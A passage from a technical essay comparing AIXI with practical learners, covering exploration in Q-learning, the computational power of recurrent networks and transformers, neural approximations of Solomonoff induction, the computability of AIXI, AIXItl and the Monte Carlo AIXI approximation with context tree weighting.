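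AIXI checks its hypotheses more directly because it compares each program's predictions with what happened, so two wrong predictions cannot cancel out. But missing data affect both designs, and AIXI can also be badly wrong about actions it has never taken.

### Random exploration on the two levers

A Q-learner needs some way to obtain those missing data. In the lever example, a pull has no effect on later ones, so the agent can set γ to 0 and estimate only the next reward from each lever. Suppose both estimates start at zero and the agent pulls left first. The reward of 0.5 raises the left estimate, while the right estimate stays at zero. If the agent always pulls the lever with the higher estimate, it will never pull the right one. If program B is true, it then earns 0.5 less than it could on every pull. Starting both estimates at 1 would solve the problem here, but a designer would have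 to know how large rewards can be.

The usual remedy is to act at random some of the time, a rule called ε-greedy. DQN began with entirely random actions and reduced their share to 10% over the first million frames. If 10% of actions are random and split evenly between the two levers, the agent tries the right lever on 5% of steps, and first does so after 20 steps on average. If the right lever gives no reward, the agent loses an average of 0.05 · 0.5 = 0.025 reward per step for as long as it runs. If the right lever gives a reward of 1, the agent switches to it but still pulls left on 5% of steps, and loses the same amount.

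AIXI instead makes a single deliberate trial. The expected totals below are for 100 pulls and assume that the Q-learner has a step size of 1, so that one pull corrects an estimate.

| Agent | If A is true | If B is true | Weighted average (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, no random actions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Q-learner, 10% random actions | 47.5 | 88.6 | 55.7 |
| AIXI | 49.5 | 100 | 59.6 |

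Random actions thus gain more than half of what AIXI gains from exploring. A smaller step size delays the switch. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for pulling right typically needs seven pulls to pass 0.5, which takes about 140 steps. Over longer lifetimes, the fixed share of random actions loses a lot of reward. If program A is true, the Q-learner loses 25,000 over a million steps, while AIXI loses 0.5. Reducing the share over time makes this loss much smaller. If the agent acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, it makes about seven random right pulls in a million steps and loses about 3.6.

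The Q-learner's experiments don't depend on a prior. If program B were 20 bits longer than program A, AIXI would try the right lever only if more than a million pulls remained, while the Q-learner would still try it after 20 steps on average. A dogmatic prior also can't stop the Q-learner from taking a forbidden action at random. But if that action does lead to a trap, the Q-learner will eventually take it.

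Random actions are also a poor way to find rewards that require a long sequence of actions. In the example by Lattimore and Hutter, a run of 29 "down" actions unlocks a higher reward. An agent that prefers "up" and acts at random 10% of the time has less than one chance in 10³⁷ of completing such a run from a given step. Some Atari games pose a similar problem. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues named Montezuma's Revenge as a game that DQN still failed at. PQN reached human level in 40 of 57 games and fell short mainly in those where rewards are hard to find, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to PQN's simple random exploration.

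### One pass through the network

Despite these weaknesses, a Q-network needs very little computation to make a decision. A single pass through DQN's network gives the Q-value of every available action (between 4 and 18 in the games of 2013), and the agent takes the action with the highest value. This computation doesn't grow with the horizon, whereas the number of histories in an exact search grows exponentially with it. Even the approximate agents in the maze experiments by Aslanides and colleagues needed 600 simulated futures for each decision.

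Most of the computation happens during training, which took 10 million frames per game for the first DQN. The learned Q-values depend on the rewards the network trained on. If the farmer's crop prices changed, the agent would have to learn new Q-values from new harvests, whereas an agent with a model of the soil could recalculate them at once.

### Bellman updates in current practice

The strongest agents of 2026 are language models, and the training methods their developers have disclosed make little use of Bellman updates. A language model first learns to predict text, without rewards. The reinforcement learning that follows relies mostly on policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to better results than usual and lower the probability of the rest.

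In 2024, Gallici and colleagues described one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as the standard choice across reinforcement learning. PPO normally also trains a value network to estimate the expected result, and that network often learns by bootstrapping. Bellman's equation then makes the learning signal less noisy, but it is not used to choose actions. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, without a value network. Its method samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Leading companies publish too little about their newest models to show how many still use a value network.

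Q-learning's targets are biased, which is one argument against using it for long tasks. In the 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park argues that these biases add up over the horizon because each estimate includes the errors of the next. If every target is 0.01 too high, the final error is 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.999. Park remains optimistic about the method but thinks it needs new algorithms. Using more real rewards in each target reduces the problem. On Atari, PQN performed best with a blend of targets of different lengths, which worked much better than the one-step target in the original equation.

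Some researchers are bringing Bellman's equation back to language models in another form. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on arithmetic problems by checking the equation over a complete answer instead of at each step. The method needs only one sampled answer per question and no separate value network. The paper presents this as a way around the need for two independent outcomes of the same action. But that need comes from randomness in the environment, and there is none when a model writes an answer, because each word it chooses is just added to the text. The problem is more likely to matter for agents that use tools or talk to people, because the same action can bring different replies.

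## Which environments a neural network can represent and learn

A network can represent only the environments that some setting of its weights captures. Even if a suitable setting exists, training may not reach it. If several settings fit the data so far, training may end at one that fails on later data. Most of what researchers know about these problems comes from networks that read or predict strings of symbols, which is what AIXI uses its programs to do.

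### A Turing machine inside a network

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine. Each unit computes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1, and all weights are rational numbers. A network of 1,058 units is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. The network takes about four steps for each step of the machine, plus some time to read the input.

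The proof packs the machine's whole tape into two numbers. Cutting the tape at the machine's current position gives two stacks, which are lists that allow access only to the top item. A stack of zeros and ones becomes a fraction q in base 4, with the digit 1 for each zero and the digit 3 for each one. The top item comes first, and q = 0 means that the stack is empty. Simple arithmetic then does all the work:

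- To add an item, replace q with q/4 + 1/4 for a zero or q/4 + 3/4 for a one.
- To read the top item of a stack that is not empty, compute 4q − 2 and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
- To remove the top item, replace q with 4q − 1 if it is a zero or 4q − 3 if it is a one.

One such stack is enough to match brackets. A string of round and square brackets is balanced if every closing bracket matches the latest bracket still open, and no bracket is left open at the end. Let a zero stand for an open round bracket and a one for an open square bracket. The string ([()]) then changes q as follows.

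| Symbol | Top of the stack before | q afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ( | empty | 0.25 |
| [ | round | 0.8125 |
| ( | square | 0.453125 |
| ) | round | 0.8125 |
| ] | square | 0.25 |
| ) | round | 0 |

Every closing bracket matches the top of the stack, and q ends at 0, so the string is balanced. The same weights work for any depth of nesting, provided q can have any number of digits. Each open bracket takes two bits, so a 16-bit fraction has room for only eight open brackets.

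The proof also lets the network run for any number of steps after the input ends, whereas ordinary networks perform one step per input symbol. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out both conditions and adds that gradient descent is unlikely to find such weights, because a slight change to them ruins the encoding. In the bracket example, removing an item multiplies any error in q by 4, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after five removals.

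If the weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits, the network can compute things that no Turing machine can. Its hypothesis class would then be larger than AIXI's, but nobody could store such weights.

### What remains at fixed precision

A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network has only finitely many states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, under this limit, simple recurrent networks can recognise exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can recognise. The proof turns an automaton into a network with one unit for each combination of state and input symbol. For the farmer who sees only bare earth, the automaton has two states (the last action was planting or resting) and two inputs, so four units are enough.

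Balanced brackets of unlimited depth are not a regular language. There are 2ᵈ ways to open d brackets of two kinds, and each requires a different series of closing brackets. A memory of b bits has only 2ᵇ states, so once d is greater than b, two of these openings must lead to the same state. The network then responds identically to both, although they need different closing brackets. A network whose state consists of 100 16-bit numbers must therefore fail on some string at depth 1,601, if not much earlier. With only one kind of bracket, the network would just have to count how many are open, and 1,600 bits can store a count of up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ − 1.

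An external memory helps only if it can grow. According to *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022), the neural Turing machine, a network that reads and writes a tape, is no more powerful than a finite automaton at finite precision, because its tape does not grow with the input. The same paper proves that a network with a growing stack, which can follow several possible courses of action at once, recognises every context-free language, such as the language of balanced brackets.

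Özkural's requirement that the hypothesis class be Turing-complete excludes ordinary networks at fixed precision. Strictly speaking, it also excludes every physical computer, since each has finite memory. A practical comparison with AIXI depends more on how quickly the memory needed for a task grows with the length of the history, and on whether training uses the available memory well.

### Transformers with and without intermediate steps

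Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process all positions in a text in parallel instead of updating a state symbol by symbol. Each layer combines information from different positions. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input does not get more consecutive steps of computation.

In 2022 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit for transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. In a single pass, these transformers can solve only problems that a certain kind of circuit with a constant number of layers can solve. Recognizing balanced brackets is within this limit, but recognizing some regular languages probably is not. For example, an automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order, can track five cups in a row as a player repeatedly swaps pairs of them. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, no such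 transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for every number of swaps.

The limit is less severe for inputs of moderate length. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that a transformer can imitate T steps of any finite automaton if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand swaps to a million would then only double the number of layers.

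A transformer can also write down intermediate results and read them back, as language models do when they reason in text. With the cups, it could write the new order after each swap, which makes each step easy. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a slightly generalised transformer can recognise every regular language if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. If it can write any polynomial number of steps in the input length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

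Transformers are also Turing-complete if they have unlimited steps and precision, but a real model can read back only a limited amount of text. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore conclude in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) that even very large transformers are not universal.

### What training finds

The parity task asks whether a string contains an even or an odd number of ones. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer by hand that solves it for strings of any length. Transformers that learn from examples usually fail on long strings, so the obstacle for this task is training.

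Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, studied this gap with 20,910 networks and 15 tasks from the lowest three levels of the hierarchy. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts problems by the memory they need: a fixed number of states for regular problems, a stack for context-free ones, a tape limited by the length of the input for context-sensitive ones, and an unlimited tape for the rest. The networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of 41 to 500, so a network would succeed only if it had learned the right procedure rather than patterns typical of short strings.

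The table gives the average percentage of correct output symbols for the best run of each type of network. Guessing would score 50% on most of these tasks and 20% on arithmetic with brackets. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% or more as success.

| Task | Level | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
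| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

Of the 15 tasks, the transformer succeeded on 2, the plain recurrent network on 4, the LSTM on 5, the network with a stack on 7 and the network with a tape on 11. On some tasks, networks fitted the short strings perfectly but failed on long ones, however much data and training time they had.

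Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the successful networks. For arithmetic with brackets, the network with a stack had learned, through gradient descent, much the same procedure that a programmer would write. It stored its latest result whenever a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed.

Transformers mark each symbol with its position, and Delétang and colleagues suspect that they failed because long strings contain position marks that were absent from training. The researchers caution that a failure shows only that their training found no suitable weights, not that none exist. In the main experiments, the networks also could not read back their own output, so they could not use written intermediate steps.

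Some later transformers did better on longer strings. In 2023 several of the same researchers trained transformers with position marks drawn at random from a much wider range, which raised accuracy on longer strings by 12% on average over the 15 tasks. In 2024 Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on sums of numbers with up to 40 digits, and it could then add 100-digit numbers, but success depended heavily on the data format and even on the random starting weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on all 15 tasks at once. The large transformer did best by a clear margin on sequences of the training length, 256 symbols, but again failed on sequences of 1,024.

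### Do networks favour short programs?

When several functions fit the data, the universal prior assigns higher probability to those with short programs. Networks are also biased toward some functions, because those functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. A single unit with two binary inputs is a small example. Its output is 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose w₁ and w₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and b can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5.

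| Function of the two inputs | Number of functions | Settings for each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or always 1 | 2 | 12 |
| "And", "or", "only the first input" and similar | 12 | 1 |
| "The inputs differ", or "the inputs are equal" | 2 | 0 |

Random weights thus produce a constant function in 24 of 36 cases, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions are constant. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with several layers and seven binary inputs. Simple functions came up repeatedly, although there are about 3 × 10³⁸ functions of seven such inputs. If all were equally likely, even billions of random networks would practically never compute the same one twice. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this bias toward simple functions as compatible with Kolmogorov complexity and convenient for approximating Solomonoff induction from limited data.

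This does not show that networks follow the universal prior. The experiment used random weights, and the bias carries over to trained networks only if gradient descent tends to find functions that many weight settings produce. Also, a function with a short program isn't always simple for a network. Parity has a very short program at any input length because it requires only one bit of memory. Yet the single unit cannot compute even its two-input version ("the inputs differ"), and Delétang's transformers scored barely above chance on parity. Changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program's length, but no such limit applies when a network can't represent a function at all.

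*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is also weak evidence that a network tends to find short programs. A compressor can exploit statistical regularities, such as frequent letters, without any such tendency. For example, the first million digits of π look statistically random, so an ordinary compressor needs about 3.3 million bits for them, but a short program can print them all.

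The best evidence that large networks use more than familiar statistics to compress data comes from tests on data unlike their training data. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and speech to 21.0%. PNG compressed the images to 61.7%, and FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3%. A transformer with 3.2 million weights compressed text to 17.0%, but its encoding of images was more than twice the original size. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) likewise found that small models can compress several kinds of data they trained on but generally transfer poorly to new kinds.

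Chinchilla's figures leave out the size of the model. Adding the bits needed to describe the network, as Schmidhuber's score for world models does, brings the total to about 140 times the size of the one-gigabyte dataset. By that measure, Chinchilla is a far worse explanation of the images than PNG, although the size of the weights would matter less with much more data.

### Training across many tasks

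A network can also acquire a prior from its training data, as in the example of the many pairs of levers. In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues explained why training across many tasks produces an approximately Bayesian predictor. Each training step draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to the symbols in the sequence. The network is never given the identity of the task.

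Suppose half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Before the first flip, the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads. Of all the sequences that start with heads, 68% continue with heads, so a network that fits the data well must predict 68% after one head. After two heads, the figure is 76%. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers because it computes these shares. The network does not need to contain the rule in any recognisable form, but it must keep some record of the flips so far. After training, its weights stay fixed, so it can learn further only through its state or the text it reads back.

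The usual training loss is the average number of bits the network needs to encode a sequence. For a predictor ρ, this equals

entropy of the mixture ξ + D(ξ ‖ ρ)

where ξ weights each task by how often it occurs in training. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, counts the extra bits that ρ needs on average because it differs from ξ. It is zero only if ρ makes the same predictions as ξ. If a network can represent the mixture and training finds the lowest possible loss, it must therefore predict as the mixture does.

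Experiments confirm this for problems simple enough to solve exactly. In work that Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues review, LSTMs matched the Bayesian predictions for coins, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. Other networks learned to predict a coin whose bias changed at unannounced moments. Over 256 flips, their total loss differed from that of the exact method by only about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits).

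Large language models fit the theory less well. As earlier flips are observed, a Bayesian forecast of a later flip must stay the same on average. In the coin example, the forecast starts at 50% and moves to 68% or 32% with equal probability, so its average remains 50%. Genewein and colleagues report that Fabian Falck and colleagues tested this property in leading language models and found systematic violations. They attribute such deviations to limited capacity and imperfect training, since the theory describes only a network that has reached the lowest possible loss.

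A network that predicts well can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions. Suppose it trains on recordings of experts who already knew each lever's reward and pulled the right lever only when its reward was 1. The network learns that a right pull is a reliable sign of program B. If it later pulls the right lever itself, it will predict as if B were true before seeing any reward. AIXI does not make this mistake, because it treats its own actions as given and updates only on percepts. Ortega has proposed the same remedy for networks, but Genewein and colleagues note that training them this way requires an environment or simulator in which they can act.

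### Training on random programs

If the training tasks determine the mixture, then training on tasks drawn from the universal prior should produce an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this by training networks on the output of random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use up to 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. They trained five types of network in three sizes on 64 million sequences each.

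Most random programs print little of interest, so the researchers also proved that programs can be drawn by methods other than fair coin flips. Any computable method yields a universal mixture, as long as every finite program has a positive probability and the probability of a string of instructions goes to zero as the string gets longer. A better method produced 137 times as many interesting programs. The choice of method still matters, because a new method amounts to a new universal machine, and the dogmatic prior shows how badly an agent can do with the wrong machine.

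The larger networks predicted the output of random programs better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor, so the networks were compared with a loose upper limit on its loss, based on the length of a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on the Chomsky tasks, which suggests that they had learned some generally useful patterns.

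In a separate experiment, the networks trained on sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions for these sources, and the large transformer and LSTM matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTM did somewhat worse and the transformer failed badly, while context tree weighting works at any length.

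These experiments do not settle how much of Solomonoff's guarantee holds for a neural network. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. The paper's own ideal learner, which starts out uncertain about which universal prior to use, is also incomputable.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a more detailed answer. They consider any predictor ρ that needs at most η bits more than the mixture on average, so that D(ξ ‖ ρ) ≤ η. Averaged over all environments according to their prior weights, the total squared error of ρ exceeds that of the mixture by at most η · ln 2. In a single environment with prior weight w, however, they can guarantee only that

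total squared error of ρ ≤ 1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

With η = 0.01, the average excess is below 0.007. For an environment with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the exact mixture's total error is at most 14, while the limit for ρ is about 11,500. Each additional bit of program length roughly doubles the limit for ρ.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. Suppose an environment always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives the opening of this sequence a probability of one in a million. A predictor could copy the mixture everywhere except for the 10,000 steps after this opening, where it guesses at random. This raises its expected loss by at most 0.01 bits, because the opening is so rare. In that environment, however, the predictor always makes all 10,000 guesses, which adds 5,000 to its total squared error. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail completely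 in an environment that was rare in training.

The same theory suggests remedying this by increasing the affected tasks' share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the data, the penalty for approximation in that family is of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. With η = 0.01, raising λ from one in a million to one in ten reduces the second term from 10,000 to 0.1.

Sterkenburg's objection still applies to sequences of unlimited length. A computable predictor that stayed within a finite η of the full universal mixture would have finite total error in every computable environment. No computable predictor can do this, because the construction that defeats every computable policy also applies to predictors. The environment runs a copy of the predictor and always prints the less likely symbol, which makes the total error infinite. The guarantees can therefore hold for a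 network only on sequences of limited length or for a smaller mixture, such as one over programs with limited time and memory.

### When no hypothesis is true

The guarantees for mixtures also assume a grain of truth, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses in the mixture. Without that assumption, the mixture still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class, though that hypothesis may predict poorly. If a hypothesis has starting weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The mixture therefore needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits than that hypothesis to encode the whole sequence.

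Suppose a predictor considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Encoding the flips using either hypothesis takes about 1.32 bits per flip in the long run, compared with 1 bit using the true probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the 80% hypothesis, and each tail multiplies them by 4 in favour of the 20% hypothesis. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8, which gives odds of about 65,000 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. With more flips, the predictor will keep switching between them, usually with great confidence.

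If the hypotheses are deterministic, the data can rule out all of them. In the lever example, a reward of 0.7 from the right lever contradicts both program A and program B, so neither keeps any weight under Bayes' rule. A network always produces some prediction, but Genewein and colleagues stress that Bayesian theory can't be used to work out what it will be outside the training distribution. There, the prediction depends on the architecture, as with the LSTM and the transformer on longer sequences.

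An agent with the wrong hypotheses may also never gather the data that would expose the mistake. Suppose the right lever gives nothing on the first pull and a reward of 1 on every later pull. With 100 pulls, an agent that considers only programs A and B tries the right lever once, gets nothing and concludes that A is true. It then pulls the left lever 99 times, always receives the 0.5 it predicted, and ends with 49.5. It would have earned 99 by staying with the right lever. AIXI might try the right lever again, because the programs it considers include one for this environment.

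## Computable approximations of AIXI

AIXI avoids the gaps of a small hypothesis class by considering every program, but no computer can do this. How closely a computable agent can approximate AIXI depends on the kind of incomputability involved, because a long enough run can approach some incomputable answers but not others.

### An answer that eventually settles

A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the correct value. The program may revise its guess many times, and in general nobody can tell how close the current one is. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever stops, but a program can start with the guess "no", run the given program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and always ends up correct.

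Solomonoff's predictions are also limit computable. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and, each time a program of length n prints a given record, add 2^(-n) to that record's total. Each total can only rise towards its true value. The estimated probability of the next symbol is one total divided by another, so it may rise and fall as it converges.

Leike and Hutter (2017) argue in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that a theory of the perfect agent must be at least limit computable to be useful in practice. They prove that no program computes AIXI's actions exactly, whichever universal machine defines the prior. If such a program existed, an environment could run a copy of it, as in the argument against computable policies, and give a reward of 1 at every step only after the agent first deviates from the program's actions. If this environment has a weight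 of 1/1024, deviating is always worth at least 1/1024 to AIXI. But AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value, which is 0, so it eventually falls below 1/1024. From then on, the program's action is not the best one in the mixture, so the program does not compute AIXI.

A program's guesses could still settle on AIXI's action, but Leike and Hutter identify two obstacles. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates of their values may keep switching in rank forever. Second, Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime counts only the rewards in futures that never end, and no finite run can show that a future never ends. The version based on Bellman's equation counts all rewards, so if rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only raise the running total.

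For the original definition, Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture for which no limit-computable policy stays within 1/9 of the optimal value after every history, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Bellman version, they prove that for any positive margin, some limit-computable policy stays within that margin of the optimal value. One way to handle ties between actions is to record a rounded value for each action and change the record only when the running estimate has moved too far from it. Because the estimates converge, the records change only finitely often and the choice of action settles. The margin can also shrink towards zero over time.

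| Definition of AIXI | Exactly optimal action | Action within a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original, fixed lifetime | Open | Limit computable |
| Original, unlimited lifetime | Not limit computable for some machines | Not limit computable for some machines |
| Bellman version | Open | Limit computable |

Hutter's 2003 description of AIXI as "only asymptotically computable" is compatible with Leike and Hutter's headline result that AIXI is not limit computable, because the two claims concern different definitions. Leike and Hutter's result applies to the original definition, which has an unlimited lifetime. Hutter's 2003 account used a fixed lifetime, which makes the values of the actions limit computable. The running estimates therefore eventually rank two actions correctly whenever their values differ. They can fail to settle on a ranking only when the values are exactly equal, and then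 either action is optimal.

Leike and Hutter also construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp that remains weakly asymptotically optimal under suitable discounting. None of these results bounds how long a program must run before it gets close to its final answer.

### AIXItl: a vote among policies

Hutter's own computable agent, AIXItl, limits both the length and the running time of its programs, which are policies rather than environments. At each step, every policy outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy could get its action chosen every time by outputting an enormous estimate, so AIXItl admits a policy only if there is a formal proof that its estimates never exceed its actual value in AIXI's mixture.

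Before the first step, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps the policies of at most l bits that have a valid one. At each later step, it runs all of these policies for at most t units of computation each. Each decision therefore takes on the order of t · 2ˡ units. With t = 1,000 and a computer that performs a billion units per second, the figures are as follows.

| Maximum length l | Units per decision | Time per decision |
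|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 bits | 1 billion | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 36 years |

Fifty bits are enough for about six characters of text. AIXItl must also search for proofs, which takes on the order of p² · 2ᵖ units for proofs of up to p bits, or about 10³⁴ for p = 100. It does this search only once, but Hutter points out that the proofs will typically be much longer than the policies they are about.

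AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits, provided that agent can justify its actions with high ratings. Hutter acknowledges that this condition matters, because some policies may act well but take too long to justify their actions, and others may have no short proof that their ratings are valid. AIXItl would not select a neural network that played chess brilliantly unless someone could prove a good lower bound on the network's reward. The selected policy may also change from one step to the next, so each policy must continue plans that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game in the middle.

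Code-breaking shows how much AIXI gains from ignoring computing time. RSA encryption relies on a public number that is the product of two large primes. A program that factors this number and decodes the message is short but extremely slow. AIXI would need very little experience to learn this program, because it penalizes programs only for their length. AIXItl could learn it only after an impractically long search.

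Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2019) removes the limit on program length. Its agent, UCAI, describes environments in a programming language whose programs always halt, such as a typed lambda calculus, so it needs no time limit. Such a language can imitate any Turing machine that has a time limit.

UCAI still has to sum over infinitely many programs, which it does one digit at a time. To find a value to three decimal places, it can ignore all programs beyond a certain length once their combined weight is small enough. A digit that UCAI has computed never changes, whereas the approximations to a limit-computable function can. Comparing two equal values would never finish, so Katayama randomises the last digits of the starting weights, which makes the probability of a tie zero.

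"More powerful" here refers to the range of environments, not to speed. UCAI's range is still smaller than AIXI's. Like any computable predictor, UCAI fails in at least one environment, and that environment must lie outside its class.

### Context trees in place of programs

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, by Joel Veness and colleagues, presents MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. The agent replaces the two parts of AIXI that take too much computation. It uses context tree weighting instead of the mixture over all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search instead of exhaustive planning.

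Context tree weighting comes from data compression. Its hypotheses are Markov models with a variable memory. Each model predicts the next bit from the latest bits of the history, and how many bits it uses can depend on what they are. One model might use only the last bit when that bit is 1, but the last three when it is 0. For each such context, the model counts the zeros and ones that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

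(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

of being 1. This probability is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after a single one and 0.9 after four ones in a row.

Suppose the history is 1010101010, and the agent considers only the two models that use at most one bit of context. One ignores the past, and the other uses the last bit. If the first two bits serve only as context, eight bits remain to predict. The root of the context tree holds the counts for all eight. One branch holds the counts for the bits that followed a 0, and the other holds the counts for the bits that followed a 1.

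| Context | Zeros | Ones | Probability from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (root) | 4 | 4 | 0.00107 |
| Last bit was 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.273 |
| Last bit was 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.273 |

The model that ignores the past assigned the eight bits a probability of 0.00107. The model that uses the last bit assigned them 0.273 · 0.273, or about 0.0748. With equal starting weights, Bayes' rule gives the second model 98.6% of the total weight. The last bit of the history is 0, so the second model predicts a 1 with probability 0.9, while the first predicts it with probability 0.5. The mixture predicts a 1 with probability of about 0.894.

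Deeper trees apply the same step at every branching point:

weighted probability = ½ · (probability from the node's own counts) + ½ · (weighted probability of one branch) · (weighted probability of the other)

At each node, half of the weight goes to models that stop there and half to models that look at one more bit. At the maximum depth, only the node's own counts remain. A model's starting weight is therefore 2^(-n), where n is the number of such choices needed to describe it. This favors simple trees, much as the universal prior favors short programs.

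This formula saves a great deal of computation. There are 5 models with up to two bits of context, 26 with up to three, and 458,330 with up to five. At a depth of five, the formula computes the exact Bayesian average over all 458,330 models, and each new bit changes only six nodes, one at each level from the root down. Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96 bits.

To model an environment with context trees, the agent encodes each action, observation and reward as bits. The trees use the actions as context but do not predict them, just as AIXI treats its own actions as given. Each bit of the percept (the observation and reward together) has its own tree, which can also use the earlier bits of the same percept.

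If the trees are deep enough and the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, always in the same way, the total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Solomonoff's bound is stronger because it limits the total error for every computable environment. An environment might output 200 random bits, followed by a bit that indicates whether the number of ones was even. A machine with two states can predict that last bit perfectly, but a context tree that uses the last 96 bits can only guess.

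### A search that learns from imagined percepts

MC-AIXI-CTW plans by simulating futures up to a fixed horizon. It stores simulated histories in a tree, with an average return for each action. Each simulation starts at the present and follows the tree, choosing actions by a rule and drawing percepts from the mixture. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it adds it and continues with random actions up to the horizon. It then updates the averages along the path with the total reward.

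At each history h in the tree, the simulation takes the action a with the highest

V(ha) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √(ln T(h) / T(ha))

Here V(ha) is the average return after the action, m is the number of steps left before the horizon, and α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards. T(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through the history, and T(ha) is the number that then took the action. The constant C controls how widely the search explores.

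Suppose 80 of 100 simulations pulled the left lever, with an average scaled return of 0.5, and 20 pulled the right lever, with an average of 0.4. With C = 0.5, the left lever scores 0.62 and the right lever 0.64, so the next simulation pulls the right lever despite its lower average. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the exact values for the model and horizon.

During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees on each imagined percept as if it were real, then reverses the updates afterwards. If an imagined pull of the right lever gives a reward, the trees predict a higher chance of reward from that lever for the rest of the simulation. The agent's search can therefore identify an experiment as worthwhile, as AIXI does, whereas Di Franco's algorithm could miss this.

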